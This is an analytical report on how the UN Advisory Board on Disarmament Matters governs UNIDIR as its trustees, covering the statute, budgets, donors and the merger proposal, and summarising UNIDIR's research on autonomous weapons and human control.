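# The UN Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters as trustee of UNIDIR and its research on AI

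## The Board, the institute and the statute that joins them

The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters is a group of fifteen experts who advise the UN Secretary-General on arms limitation and disarmament. Its members are also the trustees of a UN research body in Geneva, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which has its own statute. As trustees, they govern the institute and adopt its yearly programme of work and its budget. That programme includes UNIDIR's research on artificial intelligence (AI).

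The Secretary-General chooses the Board's members from all regions of the world for their knowledge of disarmament and international security. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), they have three functions: advising the Secretary-General, including on disarmament research within the UN system; serving as UNIDIR's trustees; and advising on the UN's disarmament information programme. The General Assembly gave the Board this mandate in December 1999. The members hold two sessions a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and the chair rotates among the regions each year. In 2026 they met as trustees on 13 January and 23 June, each time on the eve of a Board session, according to the Secretary-General's yearly report, *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026).

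UNIDIR had 81 staff by the middle of 2026 and is funded mainly by voluntary contributions. Its Director reports to the General Assembly every year. In the latest report, *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), the Director counted 132 publications and 175 events for 2025, on subjects including nuclear risk, small arms, banditry in north-west Nigeria and military AI.

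### From 1978 to 1985

Both bodies go back to the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament, in 1978. In paragraph 124 of the session's Final Document, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to appoint a board of eminent persons to advise him on disarmament studies. He appointed the Advisory Board on Disarmament Studies that autumn. At the same session, the French President, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed an international institute for disarmament research. In December 1978 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on how to set up such an institute, with advice from the new Board, which would later govern it.

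UNIDIR opened in Geneva on 1 October 1980 as an interim arrangement within the United Nations Institute for Training and Research. Its own Advisory Council adopted the first research programme in May 1981. From the start, the chair of the Board automatically chaired the Council too.

The Board members' terms expired at the end of 1981, as did the Secretary-General's own. The Secretary-General made no new appointments because he expected the Assembly's second special session on disarmament, in mid-1982, to decide what the Board should do next. The delegates never discussed it. In October 1982 he told the Assembly, in a note published as the United Nations' *Advisory Board on Disarmament Studies* (1982), that the Board still existed in principle but had no members. He also listed tasks that a revived Board might take on, including acting as UNIDIR's Advisory Council and advising him, at his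 invitation, on disarmament questions beyond studies.

The General Assembly dealt with the Board and the institute together in resolution 37/99 K on 13 December 1982. The entry for the UN General Assembly's *Institutional arrangements relating to the process of disarmament* (1982) records that the resolution passed without a vote. It asked the Secretary-General to revive the Board. It also made UNIDIR an autonomous institution, as Norway had proposed that June, based in Geneva and funded by voluntary contributions. The Board became the institute's trustees and was given the job of drafting its statute.

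"Trustees" was a stronger title than "Advisory Council", the term used in the October note, but the change did not reach every language. In the Spanish text of the resolution, the UN General Assembly still gave the Board the role of *Consejo Consultivo*, an advisory council. Only the statute made it clear that the members were to govern the institute as well as advise it.

That statute took two attempts. The trustees finished a draft in September 1983, but the Assembly sent it back. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, the expert committee that examines UN spending for the Assembly, objected that the funding clauses were vague. The drafters had tried to allow for both voluntary funding and a possible payment from the UN's regular budget, and the committee wanted the institute's financial management clearly defined from the outset. The Secretary-General's account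 of the episode, United Nations (1984), shows that the trustees had already adopted a budget for 1985, citing article III of the draft, before the second attempt succeeded.

The Assembly approved the amended text on 17 December 1984 as resolution 39/148 H. The vote was 141 to one, with three abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984). The statute took effect on 1 January 1985.

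### Articles I to IV

The statute has twelve articles, which UNIDIR (1996) reprinted in full in a brochure on its activities. Articles I to IV set out what the institute is for and who runs it.

Article I of the statute defines UNIDIR as "an autonomous institution within the framework of the United Nations". It is to conduct independent research on disarmament "and related problems, particularly international security issues", and to work closely with the UN's disarmament department, the forerunner of today's Office for Disarmament Affairs. But UNIDIR has no legal status apart from the UN's, its staff are UN officials, and it follows the UN's financial rules.

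The statute protects UNIDIR's independence from governments in firmer terms than its independence from the rest of the UN. Article IV forbids the Director and staff to seek or take instructions from any government or any authority "external to the United Nations". The statute has no matching ban on instructions from inside the organisation. UNIDIR's protections against internal pressure are the word "autonomous" in article I and its own governing body. The trustees relied on article I in January 2026, when they discussed a proposal to consolidate UNIDIR into the Office for Disarmament Affairs.

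The mandate itself is in article II, which gives the institute four aims:

- to provide the international community with fuller and more varied data on international security, the arms race and disarmament, "particularly in the nuclear field";
- to promote informed participation by all States in disarmament efforts;
- to assist negotiations with objective, factual studies;
- to carry out deeper, forward-looking and long-term research that might prompt new negotiations.

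UNIDIR must also take the General Assembly's recommendations into account and ensure participation on a fair political and geographical basis.

This wording dates from 1984 and mentions neither AI nor technology. The research on military AI has to rest on two general phrases, the "related problems" of article I and the forward-looking research of article II, which are broad enough to cover it. UNIDIR has also read its mandate broadly. In the 2026 Director's report, it described its task under the statute as ensuring that all States take part in multilateral negotiations on an equal footing, which goes well beyond promoting "informed participation". Because the mandate is so broad, article II does little to determine which subjects the institute studies in a given year. The programme of work sets those subjects, and it needs the trustees' consent.

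Article III sets out the trustees' powers. Its first paragraph makes the Board, with UNIDIR's Director as an ex officio member (by virtue of the post), the body that governs "the Institute and its work". Under the second paragraph, the trustees establish the principles and directives for the institute's activities and operations, consider and adopt its annual work programme and proposed budget estimates, and review its finances. They make recommendations to keep the institute effective and may recommend a subvention, a grant from the UN's regular budget. They may also take any other decision they think necessary for the institute to function effectively, and they carry out tasks set elsewhere in the statute, such as approving the senior fellows whom the Director picks. They must meet at least once a year.

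Under Article IV, the Secretary-General appoints the Director "after consultations with the Board", so the trustees are consulted but cannot veto the choice. The Director has overall responsibility for organising, directing and administering the institute, within the trustees' general directives. Paragraph 2 lists ten specific powers and duties. The Director drafts the work programme and the budget, submits both to the trustees, and carries them out once adopted. The Director also appoints and directs the staff, sets up consultative groups, negotiates with governments and other organisations, accepts voluntary contributions within limits set by the financial clauses, and coordinates UNIDIR's work with similar programmes elsewhere. The Director reports to the trustees on progress and submits the reports they have approved to the General Assembly. UNIDIR publishes the same list on its website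 today.

Together, the two lists leave the initiative with the Director, who writes the first version of the programme of work. The trustees can adopt it, and presumably refuse it or ask for changes. The Director is also one of the people who consider it, and the statute has no rules on voting or on stepping aside. Nothing in article III specifically entitles the trustees to choose researchers, review a study before publication or dismiss the Director. They could try to derive some of these powers from their power to take "other decisions", which has no clear limit, but the Director's authority over staff is explicit. The statute also has no procedure for a trustee who wants to shape a particular paper on autonomous weapons.

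The statute gives the Secretary-General no part in adopting the research programme, but the Secretary-General selects the trustees and appoints the institute's Director. Only the General Assembly can amend the statute.

The division of labour came up again in 2026, after the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions reviewed UNIDIR's administrative practices and reported favourably. According to the United Nations, the trustees reaffirmed that their role and the Director's were in line with articles III(2) and IV(2).

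### The trustees and the Director in 2026

D. B. Venkatesh Varma, a retired ambassador who represented India at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, chaired both of the Board's sessions in 2026. Other members include Federica Mogherini, a former European Union foreign policy chief; Patricia Espinosa Cantellano, a former foreign secretary of Mexico who later ran the UN climate convention's secretariat; Hawa Ahmed Youssouf, a former minister in Djibouti; and Marc Perrin de Brichambaut of France, a former judge at the International Criminal Court.

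Most of the rest come from universities, research institutes and advocacy groups. Karim Haggag directs the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Anton Khlopkov directs the Center for Energy and Security Studies in Moscow, and Carolina Ricardo directs the Sou da Paz Institute in São Paulo. Huaicheng Dai is secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. Heather Williams works on nuclear issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, and Elina Noor is a scholar in the Asia programme of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Nobumasa Akiyama, Patryk Pawlak, Nicholas Ritchie and Thompson Chengeta hold academic posts.

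Chengeta, a lawyer from Zimbabwe, is the member whose work is closest to UNIDIR's AI research. The Secretary-General's report of July 2026 lists him as Professor of Law and Artificial Intelligence Technologies at Liverpool John Moores University, and no other trustee on that list has a technology in their job title. He also presented findings from the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain to his fellow members that year. Ritchie, a professor of international security at York, has also touched on the subject, arguing to the Board that security risks now arise less from single weapons than from "sociotechnical systems", meaning technologies together with the people and organisations around them.

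Membership turns over quickly. An earlier version of UNIDIR's website, which named the Jamaican ambassador Shorna-Kay Richards as chair, shares only seven names with the 2026 list. The eight who left included nationals of China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and each of those countries has another national on the Board now. Khlopkov, who is Russian, stayed, so all five permanent members of the Security Council still have a national among the trustees. In early December 2026 UNIDIR listed the same fifteen people as the July report, but gave Chengeta's affiliation as the University of Johannesburg.

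Members serve in a personal capacity, as the Stockholm institute SIPRI noted when its director, Haggag, joined the Board. That does not by itself make them independent of their governments, and for a long time many of them worked for one. A dozen of the 21 trustees UNIDIR listed for 1995 held government posts, most as serving ambassadors. Nobody on the 2026 list gives a current government post as their occupation.

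The Director, Robin Geiss, is a German international lawyer who took office in April 2021. He had led a centre for international law and security at the University of Glasgow, and before that worked as a legal adviser for the International Committee of the Red Cross. *Robin Geiss*, the United Nations biography issued when Secretary-General António Guterres appointed him, stressed his work on how new technologies affect peace and security. Geiss, who drafts UNIDIR's programme of work, therefore knows the AI field at first hand, while most of the trustees who vote on the programme made their careers in other parts of diplomacy, law or arms control.

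### The Security and Technology Programme

UNIDIR does most of its AI research in its Security and Technology Programme, one of five core research programmes. The other four deal with conventional arms, weapons of mass destruction, space security, and "integrated approaches", which include work on gender and on youth. Besides AI, the Security and Technology Programme covers cybersecurity and newer fields such as quantum computing. In 2025 it held UNIDIR's first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, with more than 500 people in Geneva and another 6,000 online. UNIDIR also maintains public databases of national policies on AI and on cybersecurity.

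The programme had core status by 2022 at the latest, since it was one of the five in the research agenda for 2022–2025 that the trustees endorsed. By contrast, none of the four headings in UNIDIR's research plan for 1996 was about technology. The nearest thing to this work was an idea for a study of how sensors and mine-detection equipment could help peacekeepers.

In November 2026 UNIDIR listed Francesca Bosco, the programme's deputy head, as the programme's acting head. She and seven colleagues from the programme also make up the team of the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR launched in Geneva in 2026 to host research, training and dialogue on the subject permanently.

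## How the trustees approve the research programme and the budget

Each June the trustees adopt UNIDIR's programme of work and budget for the following year. They meet again in January or February to review the past year, and the Director may then present updated budget figures for the current year. The figures can change a good deal between the two meetings because donors supply most of the money and commit it on their own timetables.

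### From January to July 2026

On 13 January 2026 the Director told the trustees that revenue had fallen from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.5 million in 2025 (he later put the 2025 figure at $12.7 million). Spending had barely changed, at $13.6 million, because UNIDIR could draw on money carried over from earlier years. The trustees also received new budget figures for 2026, higher than the ones they had adopted in June 2025. In his report to the UN General Assembly, the Director described these figures as approved and "communicated to the Board", but did not say who had approved them.

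After the trustees adopt the estimates in June, UNIDIR draws up detailed cost plans and submits them to the UN Office at Geneva, which provides UNIDIR's financial services.

In the spring the Director drafted his yearly report, which covers the past year and plans for the next. The draft went to the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, and the trustees had the committee's comments before they met on 23 June. At that meeting they "considered, approved and adopted" the programme of work and budget estimates for 2027, according to the United Nations report on the Board's year. They endorsed the Director's report on 24 June, and both reports, dated 21 July, went to the General Assembly.

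The Assembly has little say over most of this budget. The 1984 draft statute, as the United Nations described it that November, required the Assembly to approve any money from the UN's regular budget, but the Assembly would receive the estimates for donor-funded work only "for information". Under that division, the trustees make the final decision on nearly all the AI research, because donors pay for it.

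The published plan for 2027 is in the Director's report, which the Board cites as the document it adopted. The report describes three broad areas of work but does not list studies for 2027 or give the two budget totals that the Board reported for that year. It describes the trustees' approval in June 2026 as still to come, although it came out in July. The trustees may well have worked from fuller papers, but the public ones do not show which AI projects they approved.

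### Two budgets for one year

UNIDIR plans each year with two budgets, a conservative baseline and a higher "optimal delivery" budget that covers what the institute would do if it received more money. The table compares both with the revenue and spending that the Director projected in his reports, including the report for 2024, which contained the first projection for 2026.

| Budget year and stage | Conservative budget ($m) | Optimal budget ($m) | Projected revenue ($m) | Projected spending ($m) |
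|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, in mid-2025 | 11.5 | 16.5 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| 2026, in early 2026 | 12.6 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| 2027, in mid-2026 | 15.0 | 18.5 | 10.2 | 14.4 |

The 2027 projection implies a deficit of $4.2 million, yet the trustees endorsed a baseline budget above the projected spending and an optimal budget well above that. Neither report reconciles the figures, but caution and timing probably explain most of the difference between the projected spending and the endorsed budgets.

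UNIDIR's recent revenue forecasts have been too low. It expected $10.4 million for 2025 and received $12.7 million, and its forecast for 2026 more than doubled within a year. The 2027 projection is based on data from the first quarter of 2026, and by the middle of that year UNIDIR had received $13.2 million from 36 donors, compared with $7.8 million from 21 donors at the same point in 2025. Every spending line for 2027 is about 3% higher than for 2026, which looks like an allowance for rising costs rather than for new work.

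If the low revenue forecast came true, UNIDIR would have to use its savings. It expected to start 2027 with $10.6 million in hand. Spending the conservative budget would leave about $5.8 million at the end of the year, and spending the optimal one would leave about $2.3 million. The $2.3 million would be below UNIDIR's target reserve of 15–20% of its annual budget.

In June 2026 the trustees defended flexible budgeting on the ground that funding is highly volatile. But this flexibility weakens oversight, because the trustees adopt a budget range, $3.5 million wide for 2027, and where UNIDIR ends up within it depends largely on donors.

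### Who pays

UNIDIR received $11.1 million in voluntary contributions in 2025, after refunds. The European Union gave $2.03 million and Germany $1.97 million, together more than a third of the total. Switzerland, Norway and Italy each gave between $0.9 million and $1 million, followed by Canada with $752,000, Spain with $596,000 and the Netherlands with $575,000.

All five permanent members of the Security Council contributed for the fourth year running, which UNIDIR cites as a sign of trust. The sums were modest:

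- the United Kingdom gave $388,085;
- France gave $201,266;
- the United States gave $149,589;
- Russia gave $100,000;
- China gave $20,000.

Together they paid about 8% of voluntary contributions. The United States also got back $299,830 from earlier funding, more than it contributed that year.

In 2025, donors earmarked 44% of donor revenue tightly for particular projects and 49% loosely for programmes, so UNIDIR was free to decide how to spend only 7%. The tightly earmarked share was down from 59% in 2024. The General Assembly has urged States to earmark loosely or not at all, but unearmarked contributions came to only $909,856 in 2025.

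The trustees can therefore approve work that nobody funds, and a donor can stop work they have approved, as happened in 2025. The United States, which had given $1.8 million in 2024, suspended all its funding early in the year and later only partly reversed the decision. The United Nations put UNIDIR's net loss at $1.3 million. The institute abolished three positions, and its work on the Biological Weapons Convention suffered, including a database of national measures that it had to suspend.

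### Microsoft and the question of influence

Microsoft gave UNIDIR $215,000 in 2024 and $250,000 in 2025, more than France, Russia or China gave that year. The donor table does not show the purpose of either payment. UNIDIR's page *RAISE* lists Kaja Ciglic, a senior director at Microsoft, among the members of its Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics. In UNIDIR's announcement of a two-day event on AI governance, Microsoft said it was "proud to support UNIDIR" and the roundtable.

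The trustees encouraged UNIDIR to look for private money. The institute revised its principles for dealing with companies and raised the number of private and other non-State donors from two to nine in 2024, though these gave only 2% of donor revenue. It also raises money for individual events. UNIDIR's *Call for financial contributions* (2026) sought voluntary payments towards the accessibility, visibility and impact of the institute's AI conference that June.

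A company that builds AI has an interest in how governments regulate its military use. Microsoft provides about 2% of the budget, too little to give it much influence over the institute as a whole, though the money could matter more to a single forum or project. None of the published accounts shows a donor changing a finding. Earmarking is more likely to affect which subjects UNIDIR studies, because the institute has very little unearmarked money for questions that no donor wants to fund. States also have this kind of influence, far more than Microsoft does.

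### The subvention

The UN's regular budget could in principle give UNIDIR some protection from its donors. The 1984 draft statute allowed a subvention of up to half the institute's voluntary income to support the Director and staff. For 1985 the trustees asked for the maximum, $146,500, against expected donations of $293,000. In 2025 the subvention was $786,442, or 7% of voluntary contributions.

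Almost all of this money paid for the Director ($400,626) and the Executive Officer ($317,956), and none of it paid for AI researchers. The rest went on quarterly briefings for diplomats and three events in countries outside the OECD, the group of mostly rich economies.

In a needs assessment completed around the start of 2025, the Office for Disarmament Affairs concluded that the subvention should rise by $1.3 million to cover five more posts, including the head of the Security and Technology Programme. The trustees backed the increase unanimously in February 2025 and hoped to have the money by January 2027.

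The UN's finances then got worse. The Secretary-General launched the UN80 Initiative, his programme of reforms and savings, in March 2025, according to the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025). On 30 December, the General Assembly adopted a reduced budget for 2026 without a vote, according to IISD, a sustainable-development think tank that reports on the UN. The budget cut UNIDIR's subvention by 20%, to about $629,000, which is less than the two salaries cost. UNIDIR had argued for an exemption. In 2026 the Director advised against asking for the increase that year. The trustees agreed, but asked that future oversight reports mention the favourable assessment so that they could return to the request later.

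The head of the AI programme therefore still depends on donors for a salary. The post of Deputy Director, which UNIDIR has left vacant to save money, also depends on donor funding. Its intended duties include quality control and "substantive oversight" of research.

### Where AI fits into the plan

No public table shows how much UNIDIR spends on AI. The Director's report lists spending by type, such as salaries, expert contracts and travel, and lists income by donor. Neither list gives a total for the Security and Technology Programme, which includes UNIDIR's work on AI.

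Staff numbers are the best available guide to how much of UNIDIR's work is on AI. In 2025 the Security and Technology Programme had 20.5 of the institute's 77 posts, up from 18.5 of 71 the year before. It had the most posts of any programme, ahead of conventional arms with 15.5 and weapons of mass destruction with 10. The figure overstates the AI work because the programme also covers other technologies, but it leaves out staff elsewhere in the institute who study AI's effects on gender or nuclear weapons.

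Sixteen of the 20.5 posts were for people on individual contractor agreements, which UNIDIR arranges through the UN Office for Project Services. It uses these agreements for all its researchers because they cost less than UN staff contracts and let it expand or shrink as funding changes. The agreements also make research jobs less secure. UNIDIR gave no general pay rise at the start of 2026, and the Director warned that the institute might struggle to keep its best people. By June more money had come in, and international contractors received a 5% rise.

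### The Centre of Excellence as a test case

UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on 17 June 2026, six days before the trustees met. UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) calls the centre the umbrella for all the institute's work on AI and security. Creating it was therefore one of the larger changes to the AI programme in recent years.

The public record does not show that the trustees approved the centre. When they adopted the 2026 programme of work in June 2025, they endorsed the continuation of the Security and Technology Programme, but the account of that meeting does not mention a centre. A year later the Board "took note of" the centre's launch and "warmly welcomed" its integration into the institute. The trustees heard briefings on UNIDIR's new initiatives in January and June 2026, but the Board's report combines the two meetings, so it is unclear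 whether they discussed the centre before it opened or could have altered it.

The statute probably allows this, because a centre that brings together existing projects could count as organising the institute's work, which is the Director's job. But the centre is meant to be permanent, it has its own advisory bodies, and UNIDIR intends it to expand the AI work, all of which are reasons to ask the trustees first. Nothing in the trustees' report indicates that they approved it in advance.

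The centre's funding is also hard to trace. Neither of the July reports to the General Assembly gives its budget or lists its funders. Switzerland has clearly backed the project. UNIDIR (2026) announced a briefing with Switzerland and Pakistan on the morning of the launch, partly to invite offers of support. It also announced evening speeches by the Swiss State Secretary, Alexandre Fasel, and some of the centre's "founding partners".

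According to the Director's figures, a new donor, the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva, gave $1.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than any other donor except the European Union. The table does not state what the money was for, though the timing would fit a new centre in Geneva. The foundation supports other work in the city, including a fellowship for mid-career professionals described in Interpeace's *Ten Fellows Arrive in Geneva for the Inaugural International Geneva Peace Fellowship* (2026).

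UNIDIR leads and manages the centre. According to UNIDIR, an advisory council provides "expert input", and a consultative forum brings in governments, companies, academics and civil society. UNIDIR does not describe the council as having power over the centre's budget or research, so the council does not replace the trustees. It may still have more day-to-day influence on the AI work than the trustees, who meet in that role only twice a year and must consider the whole institute. In November UNIDIR (2026) announced an event on the centre's first six months. The trustees next meet in January 2027.

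### What the trustees have changed

The reports for 2025 and 2026 record no case of the trustees refusing a programme, amending one or cutting a budget. In both years they adopted what the Director proposed. In June 2024 they also endorsed his report for 2023, according to the UN General Assembly. However, these documents are summaries for governments and would be unlikely to mention a disagreement. The Director may also adjust a proposal beforehand to avoid disagreement.

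The trustees now decide on whole programmes and a few large projects. The public record was more detailed in 1984, when the Secretary-General's breakdown of the $439,200 budget for 1985 showed planned spending on individual topics, such as $25,000 for limits on military uses of outer space and $4,000 for verification in Europe. Today's reports have no comparable line for a study of autonomous weapons.

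The trustees' visible influence is on strategy. They encouraged private fundraising and agreed to delay the subvention request. In June 2026 they supported turning the project on how people leave armed groups into a full programme in 2028. The clearest case of the members steering UNIDIR's technology work came in 2025, when they were acting as the Secretary-General's advisers rather than as trustees. They recommended that States "request and resource UNIDIR" to build a database of good practices on new technologies, in effect asking governments to pay for a project at the institute they govern.

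Outside reviews can establish that UNIDIR spends donors' money properly, but they do not test whether its AI research is sound. The Advisory Committee looks at administration and budgets, and the UN's management department has helped UNIDIR monitor its internal controls, on which the institute reports high scores. Earlier reviews also concerned its structure and finances. The phrase "irreducible core", for the posts UNIDIR cannot do without, comes from a 2015 report, and a 2018 report by the Secretary-General recommended the current mix of staff and contractors.

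### The proposal to merge UNIDIR into the Office for Disarmament Affairs

The trustees have been firmest in defending the institute's independence. In 2025 the UN80 task force grouped UNIDIR with the UN's other research and training bodies. That June the trustees warned that merging them into a single institution would do harm, because UNIDIR works on sensitive subjects and has a role in disarmament talks.

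In September 2025 the Secretary-General proposed instead that UNIDIR be "consolidated into the Office for Disarmament Affairs", with its research independence "fully respected". The Office is part of the UN Secretariat and works for the Secretary-General, so the change would have brought the researchers much closer to the officials who make and promote UN policy. In January 2026 the trustees welcomed closer alignment but maintained that UNIDIR should keep its autonomy under article I.

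That month the Office and UNIDIR set up a joint task force. In June the High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Izumi Nakamitsu, and the Director presented its plan to the trustees. The plan was milder than a merger. The two bodies would coordinate their planning, share some operational support and strengthen their communications. They would begin with coordination and pilot projects in 2026 and 2027, then move towards "a more integrated model from 2028 onward". Nakamitsu and the Director said the existing statute allowed this.

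The trustees discussed the risks to UNIDIR's independence and then endorsed the plan as "a practical and feasible way forward". Their guidance was to inform a report to the UN80 secretariat. Joint planning is the part of the plan that matters most for the AI research. If the Office gains a regular say in what UNIDIR studies, it could shape the programme of work before the Director's draft reaches the trustees. The published outline does not specify how much say the Office would have after 2028.

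## What UNIDIR's research says about autonomous weapons and military AI

UNIDIR began studying autonomous weapons in 2013. A year later, governments held their first expert meetings on them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. The talks have continued since 2017 in a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, and UNIDIR has written much of its research with that group in mind. By 2021 the institute had published 15 in-depth studies. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) relates the findings of those studies to the group's debates.

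Several early papers dealt with terminology. The campaign group Article 36 had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe the control people should keep over critical decisions to use lethal force, and UNIDIR examined the phrase in 2014. According to a summary by CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, UNIDIR called it "an approach to the discussion" but not a solution to the technical, legal and moral questions. In 2025 UNIDIR's researchers still considered the meaning of "meaningful" unsettled and were unsure whether "control" was the right word.

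Later papers distinguished autonomy, a system's freedom in how it reaches its goals, from intelligence, its ability to work out the best way of reaching them. Making a machine more intelligent does not in itself make it more autonomous, because people decide how much freedom to give it. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) warned that parts of a complex system can interact in ways nobody intended, and that backup systems can make this worse by adding complexity. Canada, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands provided dedicated funding for the study.

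### Predictability and understandability

An army might train a targeting camera on footage from a desert test range and then use it in a town on a foggy morning. In *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a 2021 Popular Science article about UNIDIR's research, the journalist Kelsey Atherton imagined such a camera misreading the reflection of a headlight.

Arthur Holland Michel, an associate researcher at UNIDIR, distinguished predictability from understandability in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020). Predictability is how far people can anticipate what a system will do, and understandability is how far they can grasp why. An army can predict what a system will do without understanding it. After enough desert trials, its engineers might know that a camera recognises tanks 19 times out of 20 without knowing which features of the image it depends on. If it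 depends on sharp shadows, that success rate won't apply in fog, and the engineers may not find out until the camera fails.

In *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's press release for the report, Holland Michel said he aimed to clear up these ambiguities and prompt new ideas for overcoming them. Spazian and colleagues later stressed that neither predictability nor understandability is fixed or universally measurable, because both depend on the user and the surroundings. For example, an engineer with a week to study the logs may understand an error that a soldier with ten seconds cannot. If commanders must understand a system and anticipate its actions before they use it, a complex system may place a heavier legal burden on them than a conventional weapon would.

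UNODA (2026) reported the same distinction in its summary of expert panels on military AI. Speakers separated technical reliability, which engineers can measure under specified conditions, from operational trust, which also depends on oversight and on how well users limit harm to civilians. One panellist defined trust as confidence in a system's reliability in its intended use. That definition is little help with the camera, because the army is using it in conditions where nobody has measured its reliability.

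### Failures that begin with data

In his next report, *Known Unknowns* (2021), Holland Michel argued that data problems will cause failures in autonomous systems that are certain to happen but impossible to foresee in detail. Spazian and colleagues list the most common data problems, and the camera could have all of them. Its training footage is incomplete because it contains no fog, and fog also lowers the quality of the live images. An enemy could feed the camera false data, for instance with a decoy. Even on a clear day, the town would look different from the desert.

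Real cases support the argument. Popular Science reported that in October 2020 a sensor company demonstrated software that the company said could tell military from civilian vehicles. The software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Researchers have also used tape to make a 35 mph speed limit sign look more like 85 to a Tesla, which then accelerated.

One error can also lead to others. Holland Michel gave the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports very few civilians in an area. Soldiers who act on the report have no particular reason to doubt it and may have no time to check. More testing helps only with the failures that testers think to look for.

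A court may be unable to hold anyone responsible for a fault that nobody could have anticipated. Yet commanders know that all autonomous systems sometimes fail, and this general knowledge might be enough to make the harm foreseeable. UNIDIR's researchers raised this paradox without resolving it. A fair objection to the whole argument is that soldiers also misidentify targets in fog. Experts in UNIDIR's table-top exercises left open, among other questions, whether to judge a system against human performance or a fixed standard.

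Those experts also asked how well synthetic data, meaning artificially generated examples, can reproduce the variety of real operations. Synthetic images of fog, for example, would be an obvious remedy for the camera. UNIDIR's *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023) examined this kind of data. In *Bytes and Battles* (2024), Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément looked at how armed forces should govern their data and what they could learn from civilian practice.

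Self-driving cars now provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) uses crash reports from San Francisco to identify four general types of failure, including missed detections. Cars have an easier job than weapons, because roads have signs and markings meant to help them, whereas an enemy will jam, deceive and hide from a weapon.

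### What the operator sees

A person watching the camera's output might catch its mistake. That depends partly on the interface, the hardware and software an operator uses to monitor, adjust and override a system. Puscas (2022) interviewed eight experts for *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* about how interfaces affect human control.

By Puscas's definition, a weapon that identifies a target but leaves the decision to fire to a person is not itself autonomous, though some of its functions are. The operator still relies on the camera's output, and will approve a strike on the headlight if they trust it too much or may ignore a real tank if they trust it too little.

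Puscas argued that an interface gives effective control only if operators can easily use it to achieve their goals and have had enough training. Machine learning makes both harder. If a system keeps learning after its operator's training ends, the operator's understanding of how it behaves will become outdated.

One possible remedy is explainable AI, a set of techniques for showing how a model reached its result. A display could highlight the part of the image that the camera had classified as a tank, and the operator might then recognise it as a headlight. But the display also gives the operator more to interpret, and Puscas warned that the added complexity could weaken human control. Puscas acknowledged that most of the available research is about automated systems that behave in fixed ways, so the conclusions about learning systems are partly extrapolated.

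### The table-top exercises

Between September 2020 and June 2021, UNIDIR asked 198 technical, military and legal experts how much autonomy they would accept in an attack. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) reports the results of six regional exercises. It gives a total of 75 countries, although its published list has only 71 names. The list includes Russia and the United States but not China.

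The experts considered four scenarios in a land war between two States. The scenarios varied in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether people were inside it, whether its location was known and how great the risk to civilians was. For each step of an attack the experts chose among four arrangements:

- full direct control, with no autonomy;
- a human "in the loop", who must approve specific actions;
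- a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene;
- a human "off the loop", who does neither.

| Step of the attack | What it involves | What the experts preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Find, fix and track | Locating the target, confirming its identity and following it | Most open to autonomy; lawyers wanted a human in the loop where civilians were at greater risk |
| Target | Final checks on risk, law and rules of engagement | With civilians at risk, lawyers leaned to full direct control; the others would also accept a human in the loop |
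| Engage | Firing, or calling off the attack | Strictest control in most scenarios; an almost even split if the target's location was known and civilians faced little or no risk |
| Assess | Judging the effect and deciding what to do next | Most varied; technical and legal experts were more cautious than military ones |

Few experts chose either extreme across all the steps. UNIDIR used the scores to start discussion and did not intend them to be statistically significant. The scenarios contained no information about the enemy's capabilities, and the experts had to assume that AI would improve only gradually over the next five to ten years.

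Persi Paoli and colleagues nevertheless concluded that systems which carry out every step without human control or supervision are "not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible". The experts' scores don't support a conclusion this strong. There was no scenario in which the experts would clearly prohibit all autonomy, and in low-risk cases some would let a machine fire unsupervised. Spazian and colleagues reached the same conclusion that year but added "in all likelihood".

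The technical part of the conclusion has held up least well. The technical experts commonly expected AI to stay brittle and narrow for the foreseeable future, and the report noted that the public could not yet use fully autonomous cars. Companies have since deployed such cars in San Francisco, and general-purpose AI models now perform a wide range of tasks. The military and legal objections depend less on the state of the technology, and commanders still have little reason to use a weapon whose behaviour they cannot limit.

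### The July 2025 report

By 2025 UNIDIR's research on military AI had expanded well beyond weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain, and invited views on the opportunities and risks. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) brought together the institute's earlier work for that debate.

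States define "military" differently. Some armed forces only fight wars, while others also guard borders, combat organised crime or deliver medical supplies. UNIDIR sorted military operations into four groups rather than imposing one definition. The groups are armed conflict; other operations that use force, such as counter-piracy; support for national security, such as helping the police; and assistance, such as disaster relief. The boundaries are loose, since a counter-terrorism operation can become an armed conflict in law if the violence is intense enough. The scheme is so broad that no State can easily claim the discussion does not concern it, but rules for a disaster-relief drone may have little in common with rules for a targeting system.

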